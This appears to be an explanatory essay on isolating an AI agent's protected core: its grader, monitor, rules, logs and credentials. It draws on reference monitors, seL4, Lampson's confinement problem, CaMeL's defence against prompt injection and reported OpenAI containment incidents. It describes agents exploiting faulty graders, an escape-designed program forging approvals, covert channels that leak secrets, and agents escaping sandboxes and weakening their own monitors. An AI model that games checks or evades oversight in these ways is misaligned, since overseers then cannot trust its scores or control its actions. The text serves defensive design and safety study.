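The standard design for protection comes from James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another resource against a list of what that program may do. Anderson set three requirements:

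- The monitor is always invoked, so no program can reach a resource without passing through it.
- The monitor is tamper-proof.
- The monitor is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

An assistant that writes itself a new payment tool may get around the first requirement, that the monitor is always invoked. The agent that removed the markers got around the second, that the monitor is tamper-proof. The third, that the monitor can be completely analysed, matters because an error in the monitor can cause the other two to fail. A language model that reviews another agent's actions can meet the first two requirements but not the third, because nobody can completely analyse billions of weights.

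Some commercial products fail the first requirement. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, compare several tools for controlling agents and find that each one works only when the agent's side calls it. Two run inside the agent's process, so any action that the developers forgot to connect to them goes unchecked. Dobrin and Chmiel built a rival system, but the weakness follows from the tools' design as they describe it.

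seL4 shows that a real monitor can meet the third requirement. It is an operating-system kernel, the part of the system that controls memory and devices for every other program. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave exactly as a formal specification requires. A computer checked every step of the proof, which was about 200,000 lines long. The proof assumed that the compiler, the processor and some 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work extended it to the compiled program and showed that the kernel enforces its access restrictions.

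Under seL4, a program can use a part of memory or a device only if it holds a capability, a token it cannot forge. Engineers could run the robot's learning program and its speed controller as separate programs. The learning program would hold a capability to send requests to the controller, but none to write to the controller's memory or to drive the motors directly. An intruder who took over the learning program could request any speed but could not change the controller's speed limit. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in handing out capabilities. If an engineer gives the learning program a capability for the motors, seL4 will allow the program to drive them directly.

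### Lampson's confinement problem

Confinement is harder to achieve than protection. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service program written by someone else. The program needs the data to do its job, but the customer wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner.

Even with files and messages blocked, a program can leak a customer's data through its bill. If the amount can take any of 1,000 plausible values, it can carry about ten bits. Lampson called this a legitimate channel, because the bill has to go to the program's owner. Data can also leak through covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information. For example, the program could work hard for one second to signal a 1 and rest for one second to signal a 0, while a second program on the same computer measures how much it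 slows down. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in just over four minutes.

Lampson's strictest solution was total isolation, in which the confined program can't call any other program. A less strict version lets it call programs that are trusted or also confined, and requires the customer to control everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. Even seL4 does not solve the whole problem, because its information-flow proof leaves out timing.

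Covert channels are less of a threat to a protected core, because a program can leak information by varying its workload but can't rewrite a grader that way. The exception is a core that depends on a secret, such as a password or a set of hidden test questions.

### What the agent may read and write

For each part of the core, a designer has to decide separately whether the agent may read it and whether the agent may write to it. An agent with write access can change the standard by which others judge it, and read access is enough for it to look for weaknesses in that standard.

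*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that separates its core from the parts it can modify. It works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a smaller circuit for a known task. Language-model agents called proposers each spend up to an hour on a problem in a fresh sandbox. A separate meta agent can propose changes to the system's prompts, tools, skills and stored lessons, together called the "genome". Everything that would let an agent change its own grade is kept in a kernel that no agent can write to.

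The table gives a reasonable policy for each part of the core, with the Infinity Machine's arrangement beside it.

| Part | May the agent read it? | May the agent write to it? | Infinity Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Yes, since it has to know its task | No | Proposers read the problem statement and see a public score |
| Grader | Only a practice version | No | Proposers can run a local checker, but the real grader and the hidden test data stay outside the sandbox |
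| Rules | Usually, so that it can follow them | No | The kernel limits which files a self-modification may touch |
| Monitor | Preferably not | No | The kernel records tool calls itself and ignores the agent's account of them |
| Logs | Past records without hidden scores | Only by adding entries through the monitor | The meta agent reads records of recent runs, and the kernel keeps the archive |
| Credentials | No | No | Passwords and keys never enter the sandbox |

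Credentials need the strictest access rule because an agent that can read a password can use it. A trusted program outside the sandbox can hold the password and add it to requests that the monitor has approved.

Logs are harder to classify because they record events that the agent produces. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Infinity Machine does not give the agent control of the code that writes its log. Its kernel also reruns each submitted solution in a separate sandbox before scoring it.

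When the meta agent proposes a change to the genome, the kernel first confirms that every protected file is byte-for-byte identical to the original and that the change affects at most 12 files. It then tests the new version on two sets of tasks and accepts the change only if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times what it was. If a score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the change for a person to examine, because such a large gain may indicate cheating.

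So far, this gate has fully tested only one change that the system derived from its own experience, a set of four lessons from earlier runs. The lessons raised one score from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the other at its maximum, but they doubled the cost, so the gate rejected them. All the system's published discoveries therefore came from its original genome, and nobody has shown how the gate would handle a harmful change designed to pass.

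### Protected graders that agents still exploited

The proposers could not alter their graders, but they exploited weaknesses in them four times, usually within one round of attempts.

| Task | Weakness in the grader | What the proposer submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Build the smallest network that adds ten-digit numbers | It did not count numbers written into the program | A network with five parameters, four of them disguised as constants, which counted as one |
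| Find a larger quantum error-correcting code | It gave partial credit for near misses | An unconfirmed code that outscored a confirmed one |
| Find planets from dips in the brightness of stars | It did not check whether a dip was physically possible | Dips of 500% to 1,200%, although a star can't lose more than 100% of its light |
| The same task with a stricter grader | It set no limit on credit for dips seen only once or twice | 240 single dips and 39 pairs |

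Isolation prevents tampering but not gaming, and all four cases were gaming. In the main experiments, 39 of the 104 recorded runs scored higher than the solution they started from, and 8 of those 39 owed some or all of their gain to a faulty grader that Ganesan later had to repair.

Hidden test data helped where the task allowed it. For the planet search, the kernel kept back later observations of the same stars and checked whether they showed the dips each claimed planet should cause. But when a problem has an exact checker, the public and hidden scores come from the same program, so a loophole in one is also in the other. Reading the agents' notes also helped, because in two of the four cases a proposer had openly described the loophole. Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or leave a sandbox, but did not search the records systematically for one.

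Protection also preserves the designers' mistakes. In a later test, the system chose its own problem and one of its agents wrote the grader, which the kernel then installed and protected. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent had entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so a poor solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. Automatic checks, a hostile audit by another agent and an independent check of the result all missed the error because they tested whether the grader accepted the right solutions but not whether it ranked them correctly.

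No proposer found a better solution, so the error had no effect. If one had, the system would have treated the solution as worse and left it out of its report. An agent that notices such an error should be able to report it but not repair it. Several of the Infinity Machine's proposers reported problems in their notes, for example when a checking program supplied with the task kept crashing.

### A test with 704 forbidden changes

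The Infinity Machine's agents were not trying to break into its kernel, but Dobrin and Chmiel tested their own safety kernel against a program that was trying to break in. Their kernel runs as a separate process and must approve each important action before it takes effect. If the kernel is unreachable or returns an invalid answer, the action doesn't happen, and the agent can't start without the kernel. Engineers call this fail-closed design. A log outside the agent's control records every approval, signed with a key that the kernel does not hold.

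Dobrin and Chmiel tested a self-improving agent that could modify its own components. They ran a copy of it with a program designed to escape, which mixed attacks on the core with harmless improvements to other parts. The program could forge or replay approvals, create its own signing keys and disguise which component it was changing. Of 1,000 attempted changes, 704 targeted the core. The kernel refused all 704 and allowed the other 296. With the emergency stop engaged, it refused a further 300 changes, including 91 harmless ones.

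The 296 approvals matter because a kernel that refused everything would also have stopped all 704 attacks. The result is still weaker than it looks, because Dobrin and Chmiel designed the attacks themselves and no outside team has yet tried to break a live installation. They also assumed that the attacker could not read the operator's signing key or change the settings of the program that supplies the kernel's policy. They checked only the kernel's decisions, not whether the approved changes lasted.

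The kernel gave the same reason for all 704 refusals, that a change to the core needs a genuine approval, so much of the test repeated one check rather than providing 704 independent tests. Engineers would learn more from a new kind of attack than from another thousand of the old kinds. Even if the attempts had been a random sample of everything an attacker might try, 704 refusals would still be consistent with a success rate of about 0.4%, at which an attacker with a thousand attempts would almost certainly succeed.

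The kernel also has a machine-checked proof, but it covers only a function that decides whether to let a request through during and after an outage. This function has just twelve possible combinations of inputs. Dobrin and Chmiel tested the signature checks and the policy rules but did not prove them correct. When they rewrote the kernel in another programming language, the old and new versions gave identical output in all 1,000 prepared cases, but a daily comparison on the live system then found nine differences that their earlier sampled checks had missed.

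The kernel can verify that a change does not alter the core, but it has no detailed policy on which other changes are acceptable, so it might well allow an agent to store the kind of coding advice that reduced SE-Agent's refusals.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

A protected core doesn't stop prompt injection if the agent receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. Some designs therefore isolate the agent's plan from everything it reads. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two language models, one that can use tools and one that reads untrusted text. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into the CaMeL system in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

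Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the latest invoice from Anna. CaMeL works as follows:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find Anna's latest invoice, extract the amount and the account number, and make the payment.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the two values.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and labels each value with its source.
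4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy.

Hidden text in the invoice can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads the invoice. The text could still make the quarantined model return the wrong account number, which the labels are meant to catch. If the policy allows payments only to accounts from the company's supplier list, the interpreter will block a payment to an account number that came from an email, or ask the user to confirm it. The program also gives the system a record of the user's request, and the attacker cannot change that record.

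CaMeL completed 77% of the simulated office tasks in AgentDojo with these guarantees, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL also processed nearly three times as much text. Somebody has to write the policies, and users who have to confirm too many actions may stop reading the confirmation requests.

Some of the lost tasks conflict with the design. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever is on a list in an email, the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the list. CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that what the quarantined model returns is true. Text in an invoice could cause that model to report €900 instead of €90, and the payment would go through if the policy had no rule about amounts. Debenedetti and colleagues describe covert channels like Lampson's. For example, if a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a private number, the owner of the page can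 learn the number by counting the visits.

### OpenAI's failures and its new measures

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came after a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments. *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (The Straits Times) covers OpenAI's report in October that two of its agents had weakened parts of the system that monitored them. The July incident was a failure to confine the agents, while the October report described a failure to protect the monitoring system from them.

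In a third incident, in September, a research model got around the internet restrictions on its sandbox. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. People were unsure whether it should have stopped, and somebody shut it down manually about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

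In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out measures for the whole life of a model, on the grounds that the July incident had shown that sandboxes alone were insufficient. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises the changes to confinement. Training environments for the most advanced models no longer have live internet access, and several barriers now surround each model: a sandbox with limited permissions, a virtual machine, and separate boundaries around the network and the cloud systems. OpenAI also continually attacks its own containment to find gaps, and reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use and then to release.

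The measure closest to a reference monitor is Control Room, a system described in *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Each research job gets an identification number and must have an approved safety case. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the program that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room denies permission and the model produces nothing more for that job.

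OpenAI put this check in the software that runs the models, not in the code for each experiment, because researchers write many different experiments and change them often. The shared software has fewer routes to guard, which makes it easier to ensure that every request passes through the check. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system is also fail-closed, meaning that model output stops if the system goes down.

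A stop can take up to 35 seconds to have full effect after Control Room receives the order, because the software stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. In September, however, most of the delay came from confusion before anyone gave the order, so a faster switch helps only if the monitors or the staff know when to use it. NDTV points out that Control Room also does not prevent a model from attempting something dangerous.

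Other measures protect the evidence. In guidelines published in September, OpenAI recommended keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage so that nobody can edit them afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. After the October report, OpenAI said it was making its monitoring harder for models to disable. OpenAI is more cautious about the safety cases that Control Room requires. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it describes a full safety case as an aspiration and concedes that it is difficult to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

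### Goals that have no separate location

All these designs assume that engineers can separate the core from the rest of the agent. They can do this for a grader or a payment rule, and they could keep a planner's written utility function in a protected file. They probably cannot do it for the goals of a neural network, because whatever serves as a goal in a trained network is spread over weights that are also used for other tasks, such as recognising doors and planning routes. Nobody knows how to make the goal read-only while the rest of the network keeps learning.

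Engineers can protect all the weights together and use a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any weight changes, to confirm that a running model is the one that passed its tests. With its weights fixed, the agent can learn only through its memory, prompts and tools, but memory alone was enough to weaken SE-Agent's refusals. The hash also shows only that the weights are unchanged, so it would not reveal that the original goals were wrong.

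A safety case need not depend on the agent's goals. Engineers can write limits on payments, file access and changes to a grader as rules about actions, as with the robot's speed limit.

This approach doesn't work for harms that no such rule can describe. When an assistant gives dangerous advice, the harmful action is an ordinary message, and whether the model refuses to send it depends mostly on its weights and on what it has read. For that kind of harm, the weights and the memory are part of the core. An agent that keeps learning has to change them, so isolation can't protect them without stopping the learning. Instead, the designers have to test the agent again after each change.

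### Correct code with false inputs

False inputs can defeat protected code, just as they can defeat a run-time monitor. Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*, give the example of agents that respond to computer break-ins. If an attacker controls the source of the logs and removes the signs of intrusion, the agents may do too little or choose the wrong repair. A false note in memory that a certain machine has already been disconnected can repeatedly have the same effect, even if no tool or model has been altered.

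Abuadbba and colleagues recommend that agents accept important evidence only if it carries a signature or has a verified origin. This stops an outsider from inserting false records in transit. It doesn't help if the source is wrong, because a signature shows who sent a message but not whether the message is true. For example, a delivery robot's camera could sign every image it takes, but the robot would still see the wrong room number if someone had put a misleading sticker on the door sign.

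A core therefore also needs a source of information that neither the attacker nor the agent can influence. The withheld observations in the Infinity Machine's planet search were such a source. A proposer could choose which dips to report, but it could not influence what the telescope recorded later.

### Agents that need open channels

By Lampson's standard, the safest agent would have no contact with anything, which would also make it useless. In one of the Infinity Machine's autonomous runs, an agent chose a problem about error-correcting codes and took 215 from a recent paper as the record. A second agent, which also had internet access, found a public leaderboard with a code of 223. Under full confinement, the system could have rediscovered a known result and announced it as a new record.

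Ganesan limited the risk by giving network access only to the agents that chose and audited the problem. The agents that searched for solutions and checked the final result worked offline, and no agent could publish anything. However, even an agent that only reads the web can send information out in its page requests, and it takes in text that strangers wrote.

This division is harder to make when an agent's work consists of dealing with other people. OpenAI's staff can give its models access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure. According to IT之家, the company relies more on the models' alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring when they have this access. An email assistant also needs a channel to the outside to do its job. A monitor can restrict whom it writes to and which files it attaches, but within those limits the content of each message depends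 on the model.
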